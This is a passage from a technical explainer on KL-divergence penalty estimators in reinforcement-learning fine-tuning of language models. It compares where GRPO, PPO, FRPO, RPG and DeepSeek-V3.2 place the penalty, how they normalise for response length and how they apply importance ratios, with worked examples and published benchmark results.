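(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T) × (s₁ + … + s_T)

It is unbiased but noisy, and there are two ways to reduce the noise. One is the leave-one-out estimator, which takes each response's total log-ratio and subtracts the mean total of the other responses in the batch, the same kind of baseline that RLOO uses.

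The cumulative estimator drops every pair in which the log-ratio comes before the score. These pairs average to zero, by the argument that justified PPO's per-token rewards, and they make up almost half of the product. What remains is

Σₜ sₜ (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T)

Tang and Munos find the cumulative estimator hard to improve further because a useful baseline for each token is difficult to compute. PPO uses its value function as this baseline.

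The table shows the weight each method puts on the scores in the three-token response from earlier sections, assuming the other responses in the batch have a mean total log-ratio of 0.5. A positive weight means the penalty lowers the token's probability.

| Token | Log-ratio | Token-level k2 in loss | Whole response | Leave-one-out | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
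| 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The difference is clearest for the second token. The token-level loss raises its probability, but the cumulative estimator lowers it because the estimator also counts the third token's log-ratio of 0.3.

### Why k2 in the loss no longer matches k1 in the reward

Liu and colleagues proved that k1 in reward and k2 in loss have the same average gradient, and they mention in a footnote that they model the entire response as one action. For one action, k2 is half the square of the total log-ratio:

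½ (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T)²

Its gradient is exactly the whole-response estimator. Token-level code computes something else:

½ (ℓ₁² + … + ℓ_T²)

This gradient contains only the products ℓₜsₜ. In the three-token example, half the square of the sum gives a loss of 0.18 and weights every score by 0.6. Half the sum of the squares gives a loss of 0.13 and weights the scores by 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3.

The equivalence therefore holds for the first formula but not the second. k1 in reward keeps the future terms because the policy gradient credits each token with the rewards that follow it. k3+, applied token by token, omits the same future terms as k2 because it uses k2's gradient. An implementation could square the total log-ratio instead, but its gradient would then be as noisy as the whole-response estimator without a baseline.

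The token-level loss is enough if the later token KLs don't depend on what the policy chooses now, because the future terms then average to zero. This condition rarely holds for language models, since an unusual opening can lead to text on which the policy and the reference model disagree for many tokens.

*A Comedy of Estimators* includes a small test with two models that generate binary sequences, where the probability of a 1 depends on how many 1s came before. The sequence KL and its gradient have exact formulas in this setting. The test compared k1 and k3, each used in the reward and in the loss, over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. Only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient.

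### Distilling a 70B model into an 8B one

Tang and Munos tested the future terms at a realistic scale by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The policy was Llama 3.1 8B and the reference was Llama 3.1 70B, both already tuned to follow instructions. The policy answered 7,500 training questions from the MATH benchmark, with four samples per gradient estimate, and was trained to minimise its reverse KL to the reference, with no reward.

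Among the token-level losses, the log-ratio times the score reduced the sequence KL, while k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. The whole-response estimator, though noisy, reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss, and the leave-one-out and cumulative estimators reduced it faster still.

This is good evidence that the future terms matter when the two models are far apart. It is weaker evidence that they matter for an ordinary KL penalty, because a policy in reinforcement learning normally starts as a copy of the reference. At that point the log-ratios and the future terms are all zero, and the future terms become important only as the policy moves away from the reference.

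### Future terms in GRPO

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *PRL*, published in January, added the missing terms to GRPO. A later revision calls the method FRPO, for Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization. It computes GRPO's group advantage from the rewards alone and then subtracts the KL still to come:

advantage of token t = Aᵢ − β (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T)

The code treats this value as a constant and uses it in PPO's clipped objective. The change takes about ten lines, because the log-ratios are already available and the code only has to take their running sum from the end of the response. For the three-token response with an advantage of 1 and β = 0.04, the weights are 0.976, 0.992 and 0.988. GRPO's k3 loss gave 0.987, 1.004 and 0.990, so the second token's penalty has changed sign.

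Yao and colleagues also derive the terms that token-level k3 in the loss omits. With these terms included, the correct weight on a token's score is its own log-ratio plus the k3 values of all later tokens. Those k3 values have the same mean as the later log-ratios, so the average gradient equals that of the cumulative estimator.

FRPO subtracts the KL after normalising the rewards, because subtracting a response's total KL first would distort the advantages, as in the earlier GRPO example with two prompts, and would give every token in the response the same penalty. Normalising the penalised rewards separately at each token position would keep the differences between tokens, but responses vary in length, so only a few reach the late positions, and their mean and standard deviation are unreliable.

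The January experiments compared the method with GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks, measuring the share of problems a model solved at least once in eight attempts. The average rose from 64.4% to 66.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but hardly changed for three other models: from 72.1% to 72.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 33.4% to 33.0% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 51.2% to 51.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. The January version also kept a separate KL term in the loss.

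The revision used Qwen3 base models, six benchmarks and β = 0.01. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, then the average accuracy of a single attempt. Both are unweighted means of the published scores over the six benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO without KL | GRPO with KL in loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 / 30.6 | 50.9 / 30.6 | 52.2 / 30.7 |
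| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 / 42.5 | 68.3 / 48.7 | 66.6 / 46.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.6 / 49.9 | 61.8 / 45.7 | 72.6 / 53.6 |

A fourth arrangement, with the KL subtracted from the reward before normalisation, collapsed at all three model sizes. FRPO was clearly best for the largest model, but the loss term did better at 4B, and at 1.7B the average accuracies were almost identical. The published standard deviations come from resampling the models' answers, not from repeating the training, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

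It is also hard to know whether the penalties were equally strong. FRPO sums the remaining log-ratios, while GRPO takes a mean, so the same β has a different effect in each method.

### Length in the reward and in the loss

With a mean log-ratio of 0.02 per token and β = 0.05, a summed penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward of a 100-token response and 1.0 from the reward of a 1,000-token response. If the code divides each total by the response's length, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 for both.

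With the summed penalty in the reward, the policy has an incentive to stop early. Ending the response at token 100 avoids a further penalty of 0.9 on average, and the gradient for the choice between stopping and continuing includes this difference through the future terms. A longer answer is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward before the penalty by at least 0.9.

A token-level penalty in the loss creates no such incentive, even if the code sums over tokens without dividing by length. The long response still contributes ten times as much to the loss, but automatic differentiation treats the sampled length as fixed. The gradient for the decision to continue includes only that token's own log-ratio and none of the 0.9. DeepSeek's concern that PPO's cumulative KL may penalise length therefore depends on the penalty being in the reward as well as on the sum. Moving the penalty into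 the loss would have removed this pressure even without GRPO's division by length.

FRPO restores the future terms, which also restores the pressure towards short answers. Yao and colleagues nevertheless observed longer responses from FRPO in their case studies. Their β of 0.01 makes the pressure fairly weak, and a few examples cannot show whether length increased overall.

Dividing the penalty by length within the reward creates a different incentive, because the policy can reduce its penalty by padding the response with ordinary text. A response with 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 2 has a mean of 0.02. If the policy adds 100 tokens whose probabilities match the reference exactly, the mean falls to 0.01 and the penalty halves, although the sequence KL is unchanged.

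### Dividing the loss by length, by batch tokens or by a constant

When the penalty is in the loss, the divisor usually also applies to the reward term. GRPO divides each response's terms by the number of tokens in that response. DAPO, a GRPO variant from Yu and colleagues (2025), divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Dr. GRPO, introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), does not divide by response length, and its code divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead.

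For a group with one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and a constant of 1,000, the tokens receive these weights:

| Divisor | Each token, 100-token response | Each token, 1,000-token response | Total weight of the long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (GRPO) | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 50% |
| Tokens in the group (DAPO) | 0.00091 | 0.00091 | 91% |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 91% |

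As long as the advantage and the penalty have the same divisor, each of these divisors scales both equally at a given token, and β remains the ratio between them. The choice of divisor does change how much each response counts. With GRPO's divisor, a token in the short response has ten times the influence of one in the long response, so both the reward and the penalty act more strongly on short responses.

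β does change its meaning if the two terms have different divisors. *A Comedy of Estimators* writes GRPO's objective with the KL outside the average over tokens, and elsewhere estimates that KL as a sum over tokens. If code followed this literally, it would divide the reward term by length but not the penalty. A β of 0.05 would then act like 5 in a 100-token response and like 50 in a 1,000-token response. *DeepSeekMath* puts both terms inside the average, which avoids the problem.

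The choice of divisor also affects how update size changes as answers grow longer during training. GRPO and DAPO keep the total token weight in a group the same regardless of response length. With a constant divisor, responses that are ten times as long have ten times the total weight, so their gradients can be larger. Optimisers that rescale their updates, such as Adam, partly offset this.

Dividing the reward term by response length affects the incentive to write short answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that a correct answer with a positive advantage gets a larger update per token when it is short, which favours brevity. A wrong answer gets a smaller negative update per token when it is long, so training does less to discourage long mistakes. DAPO argues for equal token weights on similar grounds. It says that GRPO's average gives less weight to each token in a long response,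 so the policy learns too little from good long reasoning and from long stretches of repetition.

Underlying both arguments is a failure of the zero-mean property of the score. If T is the length of the response, then

E[ (1/T) ∇log π(y) ] = ∇E[1/T]

This is not zero, because the policy can change how long its responses are. Subtracting a constant from every advantage therefore now changes the average gradient. The same applies to k1 in the loss, whose average gradient is zero for a single choice. Dividing by response length makes that average β∇E[1/T], so minimising the loss makes responses longer. The reference model still has no effect on the average gradient. Dividing by a constant instead makes the average zero again. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group brings it close to zero when the group is large, because each response then has little influence on the total.

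DAPO and Dr. GRPO dropped the KL penalty, so their experiments tested these divisors only on the reward term. The consequences for β follow from the formulas, but neither paper measured them.

### How noise grows with length

The future terms are necessary for the correct gradient, but they also add noise. To see how much, suppose a response consists of T independent tokens, each with the probabilities of the two-answer example (0.8 and 0.2 for the policy, 0.5 and 0.5 for the reference), and one parameter θ controls them all. The true gradient is 0.222 × T. In this example, earlier tokens do not affect later KLs, so the token-level loss is correct and the future terms add only noise. The table gives the standard deviation of each single-response estimate as a multiple of the true gradient.

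| Estimator | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level k2 in loss | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Whole response | 3.6 | 11.0 |
| Cumulative | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Whole response, mean log-ratio subtracted | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cumulative, mean log-ratios subtracted | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The whole-response estimator multiplies the total log-ratio, which grows in proportion to T, by the total score, whose typical size grows with √T. The gradient grows in proportion to T, so the relative noise grows with √T. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the gradient takes about 1,300 responses of 100 tokens or 12,000 responses of 1,000 tokens. Subtracting the mean total log-ratio reduces this to about 200 responses at either length.

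At 0.193 nats per token, this policy is far from its reference. At 0.02 nats per token, the whole-response figures would be about 1.7 and 3.5, so they would still grow, but more slowly. The cumulative estimator removes some of the noise but doesn't change how fast the noise grows. A baseline is therefore more valuable for long responses, and methods that sample several responses per prompt, such as RLOO, can calculate one with almost no extra computation.

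FRPO's sum of future log-ratios has no baseline by default. Yao and colleagues tried one in a variant that uses k3 instead of the log-ratio. They subtracted the batch's mean KL per token multiplied by the number of tokens left in the response. Scores fell on five of the six benchmarks, and the MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 68.3%. They suspect that the baseline was too coarse. Another possible cause is that the number of tokens left depends on what the policy writes next, so this is not a true baseline. Subtracting it also cancels most of the penalty for writing a longer response, whereas a mean over the other responses would leave that penalty in place.

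## Reused samples and the missing importance ratio, 2025

The gradient formulas for k2 and k3 in the loss assume that the current policy generated the samples. In practice, most updates use samples from a slightly different policy.

### How samples become off-policy

Section 1 described two common reasons that samples come from a different policy than the one being trained: several updates per batch and asynchronous generation. A third, differences between generation and training software, is easier to overlook. DeepSeek's (2025) report on its open model DeepSeek-V3.2 links these differences to the heavy optimisation of generation software. Suppose that, with the same weights, the generation software gives a sampled token a probability of 0.50 and the training software gives it 0.45. The true importance ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, but code that recomputes the denominator with the training software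 gets 0.45/0.45 = 1. Such code corrects for policy updates but not for the software mismatch.

The mismatch can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. A small numerical difference can change which experts are used, and so change the probabilities abruptly. DeepSeek's training code therefore reuses the experts that the generation software selected.

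Truncated sampling also makes the sampling distribution differ from the policy. Top-p and top-k sampling exclude the least probable tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and generation excludes the third, the others appear with probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333. Their importance ratio is 0.9 although the policy has not changed. No ratio can correct for the missing third token, because it never appears in the batch. DeepSeek stores the excluded tokens and excludes them from the policy during training too, so that both distributions cover the same tokens.

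### GRPO's KL term on old samples

Zhang and colleagues pointed out in May 2025 that GRPO's k3 term lacks the importance ratio that its reward term includes. In October, Liu and colleagues noted more broadly that implementations commonly omit the ratio, whichever estimator they use in the loss.

The two-answer example shows the size of the error. As in section 1, an older policy generated the batch with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the current policy is at 0.8 and 0.2. The gradient of k3 is 0.075 for A and 1.2 for B. B makes up half of the batch instead of a fifth, so the average is

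0.5 × 0.075 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.638

This is almost three times the true gradient of 0.222. The ratios of 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B can correct it, but the result depends on whether the code differentiates the ratio or holds it constant.

| Estimator in the loss | No ratio | Ratio held constant | Ratio differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.300 | 0 | **0.222** |
| k2 | 0.414 | **0.222** | 0.172 |
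| k3 | 0.638 | 0.300 | **0.222** |

Holding the ratio constant corrects the sampling and gives the same gradients as fresh samples. For k3 that is still the forward-KL gradient.

The first entry for k1 is negative. On fresh samples, k1 in the loss only adds noise. On old samples, minimising k1 lowers the average log-probability of the answers in the batch, which pushes the current policy further from the policy that generated them.

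### Why the ratio must be differentiated

Write ρ for the importance ratio and s for the score. The corrected penalty is ρ × k3. The generating policy is fixed, so the derivative of ρ is ρs, and the product rule gives

∇(ρ k3) = ρ k3 s + ρ (1 − r) s = ρ (−log r) s

The last step uses k3 = r − 1 − log r. Since −log r is the log-ratio, the result is the log-ratio times the score, weighted by ρ. Averaged over the old batch, this is the reverse-KL gradient at the current policy:

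0.5 × 1.6 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.222

The importance ratio equals 1 on fresh samples, but differentiating it still restores the in-reward part of the gradient from section 5. In the example, 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222.

To compute the ratio, the code subtracts a detached copy of the generating policy's log-probability from log π and exponentiates the result. For fresh samples, the two values are the same, so the ratio equals 1 and looks redundant. But replacing it with 1, or detaching the whole ratio, gives the gradient of 0.300 again.

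k2 needs the opposite treatment, because its gradient is already correct without the extra term. The note *Different KL Estimators and their correctness for Reinforcement Learning* observes that k2 with a detached ratio and k3 with a differentiated one give identical gradients for every sample. k1 with a differentiated ratio is also correct on average, but it carries an extra ρ × score for each sample. On the old batch, this raises the standard deviation of the gradient from 0.07 to 0.25.

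Liu and colleagues propose a different correction. They take the weight that the loss puts on the score, hold it constant and multiply it by the importance ratio. For k2, the weight is the log-ratio and the gradient is 0.222. For k3, the weight is 1 − r and the gradient is 0.300, so their method corrects k3 for old samples but doesn't turn it into a reverse-KL penalty.

They also advise recomputing the weight for each pass over the batch. This matters for penalties in the reward too. If the code stores the log-ratios when it generates the batch, the ratio corrects how much each sample counts, but the penalties are out of date. In the example, the older policy equals the reference, so every stored log-ratio is zero and the penalty has no gradient. The missing part is the gradient of the KL from the current policy to the generating one, which is small as long as each batch changes the policy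 only a little.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 adopts the correction

In December 2025, DeepSeek used the corrected term in training a large open model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It kept GRPO but multiplied k3 by the token's importance ratio. DeepSeek calls the result an unbiased KL estimate and says its gradient is also unbiased. The gradient is unbiased only if the code differentiates the ratio.

DeepSeek's main objection to the original term is that when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does, the gradient of k3 puts an unbounded weight on raising that probability. According to DeepSeek, the resulting noisy updates accumulate, degrade later samples and make training unstable.

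The next table gives the weights on the score for a sampled token when the reference and the generating policy both assign it a probability of 0.2. A negative weight means the penalty raises the token's probability.

| Current probability | k3 without ratio: 1 − r | k3 with ratio: ρ × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −9 | −0.23 |
| 0.0002 | −999 | −0.007 |

The corrected weight shrinks again as the probability approaches zero, because ρ falls faster than the log-ratio grows. Its size in this direction is at most 0.368 × ref/old, where old is the probability under the generating policy. This limit can be high for a token that the generating policy made very unlikely, but such tokens seldom appear in a batch.

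In the first row, where the policy has tripled the token's probability, the correction instead makes the penalty pull it back five times as hard. A stronger pull is appropriate because k3 in the loss is too weak in this direction, but multiplying by ρ also makes the gradient noisier when the policy has moved far from the one that generated the batch.

DeepSeek introduces the new KL term together with three other changes meant to stabilise training: the fixed expert selection, the stored list of excluded tokens, and the removal of some off-policy responses from the reward term. It reports an observed benefit for each of these three changes, but for the KL correction it gives only the theoretical argument and doesn't compare runs with and without the ratio. We therefore can't tell from the model's scores how much the correction contributed. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty, or none,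 can work better in domains such as mathematics, where the choice of KL term would then make little difference.

### Unbiased for tokens, not for responses

"Unbiased" here refers to the token KL after a given prefix. The token's ratio corrects for sampling that token from the generating policy, but not for sampling the prefix from it.

In the two-token example from section 1, the current policy starts with A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2. The second token has a KL of 0 after A and 0.193 after B. Suppose the batch comes from an older policy that started with A and B equally often. With token ratios, the average penalty is

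0.193 + 0.5 × 0.193 = 0.289

The sequence KL is 0.193 + 0.2 × 0.193 = 0.231. Each token's KL is correct, but half the responses in the batch start with B, whereas a fifth would under the current policy. Multiplying the second token's penalty by the first token's ratio, which is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when the first token is B, would give the correct total.

For a long response, this means multiplying the ratios of all the tokens up to the one being penalised, and the product quickly becomes too variable to use. Suppose the token ratios are independent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation of the product is then 0.53 after 100 tokens, 3.3 after 1,000 and about 260,000 after 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, nearly every response has a weight close to zero, and a few extremely rare ones account for the average.

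Liu and colleagues derive their correction for whole responses. They recommend computing the ratio from the summed log-probabilities and suggest capping it to prevent numerical overflow. A cap reduces the noise but makes the estimate biased again. GRPO's reward term already approximates the whole-response ratio with token ratios, so DeepSeek-V3.2 does the same in the KL term.

Even with corrected prefixes, a token-level loss would not give the gradient of the sequence KL, because it also lacks the future terms described in section 6.

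### How clipping affects the penalty

Clipping can switch off a KL penalty in the reward but not GRPO's penalty in the loss (section 4). Suppose a token has an importance ratio of 1.3, above an upper clipping limit of 1.2. Its advantage from the reward is 0.5, its log-ratio is 2, and β is 0.1.

With the penalty in the reward, the combined advantage is 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. This is positive, so clipping removes the token's gradient, including the penalty's contribution. If the log-ratio were 6, the combined advantage would be −0.1. PPO does not clip a negative advantage when the ratio is too high, so the update would lower the token's probability. When the ratio is above the clip range, the penalty therefore affects the update only if it outweighs the reward.

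When the penalty is in the loss and outside the clipping, its weight on the score is 0.1 × 1.3 × 2 = 0.26 with the importance ratio, compared with 0.086 in the original GRPO term.

Liu and colleagues consider the combined form the most robust, but they also give a version that clips the reward and the penalty separately, so that the two can have different limits. The printed formula for this version subtracts the minimum of the clipped and unclipped penalties. For a token that the policy favours too much, this switches the penalty off once the ratio exceeds 1.2, which is when it is needed. Using the maximum instead would keep the penalty on and follow PPO's usual rule.

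DeepSeek leaves the penalty outside the clipping, so nothing in the objective limits the penalty's importance ratio. DeepSeek removes a response from the reward term if it has a negative advantage and the current policy has made its tokens much less probable on average than they were during generation. The penalty still applies to these responses. The original k3 term could have had enormous weights on them, but the importance ratio keeps the weights small.

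### Regularised policy gradients

Besides repairing GRPO's KL term, Zhang and colleagues derived a family of methods called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG). They started from a chosen objective and worked out which loss has its exact gradient on old samples. The family covers both directions of KL and two kinds of loss. One kind is fully differentiable. The other, RPG-REINFORCE, holds the weight on the score constant and multiplies it by log π.

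The penalty in RPG measures the distance from the policy that generated the samples, which the code updates periodically, rather than from a fixed reference. The importance ratio is therefore also the ratio inside the KL. For the two versions used in the main experiments, the penalties in the differentiable loss are

forward: β (ρ − 1 − log ρ)

reverse: β (ρ log ρ − ρ)

The reverse penalty equals the corrected term ρ × k3 with the generating policy as the reference, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. Both penalties have zero gradient at ρ = 1, so they act only after the policy has moved away from the generating policy. They limit how fast the policy changes but do not hold it near the original model. The code needs only the stored log-probabilities of the generating policy, which saves the memory needed for a separate reference model.

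Large ratios would make these updates unstable, so Zhang and colleagues also clip the ratios. For samples with a negative advantage, they add a second limit to PPO's clipping to cap the weight when the ratio is very high.

They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems for 400 steps, with a context of about 8,000 tokens. The table shows percentage accuracy on two years of the AIME competition, averaged over 32 responses per problem. "Best" is the highest score during training.

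| Method | AIME 2024, step 400 | AIME 2024, best | AIME 2025, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5 | 44.0 | 40.6 |
| DAPO | 54.4 | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| RPG, forward KL | 59.4 | 61.8 | 48.7 |
| RPG, reverse KL | 45.4 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RPG-REINFORCE, forward KL | 59.1 | 59.6 | 50.3 |
| RPG-REINFORCE, reverse KL | 57.1 | 57.8 | 52.1 |

All four RPG versions beat GRPO, and three of them beat DAPO on both competitions. The paper's headline result is 52% on AIME 2025, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model. The 52% comes from the run's best checkpoint, and the run finished at 50.7%. Picking a checkpoint by its test score favours runs whose scores fluctuate. AIME also has only 30 problems per year, so five percentage points amount to one or two problems.

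The large lead over GRPO is weak evidence for the importance ratio because the RPG runs also used DAPO's methods for filtering prompts and discouraging overlong answers, a wider clipping range than GRPO's, and a reference that moves with the policy. DAPO is a closer comparison because it shares the filtering, the length penalty and the clipping range, but it has no KL penalty. A direct test would add the ratio to GRPO's k3 term and change nothing else, but the main comparison contains no such run.

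## Training runs that compared the choices, 2025 and 2026

According to the gradient analyses, putting k1 in the reward should hold the policy near the reference with the right strength. Putting k3 in the loss should also hold it there, but not with the right strength. The analyses also imply that k1 in the loss should only add noise and that k3 in the reward should tend to drive the policy away from the reference. Three teams tested some of these predictions on ordinary language models, and a fourth used a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked response instead of writing it from left to right.

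None of the results supports using k1 in loss or k3 in reward. The results differ on k3 in loss, the version GRPO uses. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, it scored consistently lower than k1 in reward. In benchmark tests by Liu and colleagues, it scored slightly higher than k2 in loss, and Tang and Munos found almost no difference between it and the correct gradient.

### Four placements on one dataset

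*A Comedy of Estimators* reports the widest comparison. Its runs started from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the 7,500 training questions of MATH, with fresh samples for every update. The policy generated five responses per question, of up to 1,024 tokens each, and a program gave each response a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The runs used RLOO to compute advantages. The reference model was the starting model, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

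| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Stable, higher scores | Stable, higher scores |
| k3 in loss | Stable, lower scores | Stable, lower scores |
| k1 in loss | Unstable at two of the four β values | Unstable at three of the four β values |
| k3 in reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

Training with k3 in the reward collapsed even at a small coefficient, β = 0.05. This fits the theory, in which this placement rewards forward KL without limit.

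k1 in reward probably owes some of its stability to the algorithm around it. In the 2026 experiments by Yao and colleagues, subtracting the KL from the reward collapsed at all three model sizes, but their code then divided the penalised rewards by the group's standard deviation. RLOO does not make that division, so it cannot inflate small differences in the penalty when all the answers to a question are correct.

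### k1 in loss: harmless noise or collapse

*A Comedy of Estimators* is inconsistent about which β values made Qwen's training unstable with k1 in the loss. According to the text, training was unstable at 0.3 and 1, while runs at 0.05 and 0.1 performed about as well as training without a penalty. According to the caption of the corresponding figure, training was unstable at 0.1 and 1. Another experiment weakly supports the text, because Qwen trained well at β = 0.1 with k1 in both the reward and the loss, a setup that includes the same noise.

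For Llama, the runs with β set to 0.05, 0.3 and 1 were unstable, but the run at 0.1 was stable. The noise from k1 in loss is proportional to β, so the run at 0.05 should have been more stable than the one at 0.1. Chance differences between runs probably had a large effect on these results, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

Liu and colleagues saw much less harm at β = 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics problems, using 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt for each update. Over about 200 steps, the curves for reward, accuracy and response length with k1 in loss were almost the same as those without a penalty. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reward and accuracy again stayed close to those of the run without a penalty, but late in training the policy with k1 in loss suddenly moved further from the reference than the policy with no penalty. Liu and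 colleagues attribute the jump to noise in the gradient.

The scale of the advantages may explain part of the difference between the two studies. k1 in loss has the same effect as subtracting β from every advantage. If three of five answers are correct, RLOO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one −0.75. With β = 1, these become −0.5 and −1.75, so the update lowers the probability of every sampled answer, including the correct ones. The effect of the shift cancels over many samples, but a single update can be badly wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a group with half its answers correct has advantages of 1 and −1. With β = 0.5, these become 0.5 and −1.5, and the update still raises the probability of the correct answers. The studies also used different models and data, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

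Older samples make k1 in loss worse. With k1 in loss and four updates per batch, Qwen collapsed at every β that *A Comedy of Estimators* tested. A run with k1 in reward and four updates per batch remained stable. The paper suggests that the off-policy samples caused the collapse. This fits the gradient of k1 in loss, which is noisy and, by the second update on a batch, also systematically pushes the policy further from the one that generated the samples.

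### k3 in loss against the correct gradient

*A Comedy of Estimators* compares its two stable choices, k1 in reward and k3 in loss, after 250 training steps. The in-domain tests were MATH500 (a subset of the MATH test questions) and MATH² (a set of harder problems). The out-of-domain tests were the college physics, chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU benchmark. At β = 0.05, k1 in reward scored higher on every test. The table gives the average relative gains.

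| | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are percentages of the score for k3 in loss, not percentage points, so a gain of 19.06% would raise a score of 40% to 47.6%. The larger gain is out of domain for Qwen and in domain for Llama, so there is no sign that the correct gradient helps generalisation in particular. Each score averages 32 answers per question and three seeds. The paper mentions the seeds when describing the final evaluations, so variation between them may not reflect how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

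A further experiment tested putting the penalty in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient for on-policy samples. Qwen was trained for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with k1 in the reward, k1 in both places, k3 in both places, or k3 in the loss. The first three performed similarly during training, and all beat k3 in the loss on every test. k1 in the reward did best on in-domain tests, and k3 in both places did best on out-of-domain tests.

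This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the gradient matters. The only difference between using k3 in both the reward and the loss and using it in the loss alone is the reward term, which makes training collapse when used by itself. But adding that term corrects two errors, because it changes each token's own gradient from forward to reverse KL and supplies the future terms. Token-level k2 in the loss would correct only the first error, but the comparison does not include it.

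Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 in the loss, using the same set-up as their k1 runs. At both model sizes, k2 kept the policy closer to the reference and gave a less variable reward. With the 7B model, k3 gave higher reward and higher accuracy in the early and middle parts of training, and its responses were shorter and varied more in length.

Their benchmark results are less favourable to either penalty. The table gives average percentage scores on six mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

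| | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

Scores with k2 and k3 differ by at most 1.8 points, while either penalty lowers the 7B model's scores by at least 10 points in mathematics and more than 28 in general reasoning. The experiment shows clearly what each term does to the policy, but its benchmark scores come from a much stronger penalty than earlier recipes used. Its β of 0.5 was more than 12 times the value in *DeepSeekMath* and 500 times the value for DeepSeek-R1.

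The penalty seems to have kept the 7B model from fully learning the expected answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a general test made up mostly of four-choice science questions, the model scored 18.2% before training, which is worse than guessing. After training on mathematics, it scored 81.7% without a penalty, 31.3% with k2 and 29.6% with k3. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it that much science, so most of the gain without a penalty probably came from learning to answer in a form that the scoring program recognises. The training curves support this explanation, since the share of correctly formatted responses approached 100% without a penalty but stayed below 80% with either k2 or k3.

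Tang and Munos instead plotted training reward against sequence KL. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same MATH questions, with a reward for matching the correct answer. A better penalty should give more reward at the same KL. k1 in loss was the least efficient at every β, as expected, since it doesn't restrain the policy. k3 in loss and the log-ratio times the score gave similar curves at β = 0.001, the value Tang and Munos plot, and at other values.

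They suspect the policy stayed so close to the reference that the forward and reverse KL were nearly equal. Their distillation runs, in which the two models started far apart, did separate the two gradients. They expect that long reinforcement-learning runs might too, but did not test this.

### The same β can restrain a policy differently

*A Comedy of Estimators* and Liu and colleagues both compare final scores at equal β. These comparisons may not be fair, because the same β can restrain the policy by different amounts under different choices. In the two-answer example, A earns 1, B earns 0, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 0.721, the correct gradient balances the reward when the policy gives A a probability of 0.8, while k3 in loss balances it at 0.756.

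If A is the correct answer, k1 in reward therefore scores 5.8% higher than k3 in loss in relative terms, but only because k3 in loss kept the policy closer to the reference. Raising β to 0.885 for k1 in reward would produce the same policy as k3 in loss. With only two answers, every choice that restrains the policy moves it along the same curve of reward against KL, and β determines where it stops.

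Weaker restraint on the policy may also explain the higher scores in the larger experiments. For Qwen, *A Comedy of Estimators* reports a higher score and a higher forward KL with k1 in reward than with k3 in loss. Lower values of β also improved the scores in that paper for both of the stable choices. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, k3 in loss let the policy drift further than k2 did and scored slightly higher. These comparisons don't prove the explanation, since forward KL is only one measure of distance, but they cannot rule it out.

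For Llama models, Tang and Munos found one shared curve, while *A Comedy of Estimators* found a difference of 15.94% at a fixed β of 0.05. Both findings can be correct if the choices share a curve but stop at different points on it.

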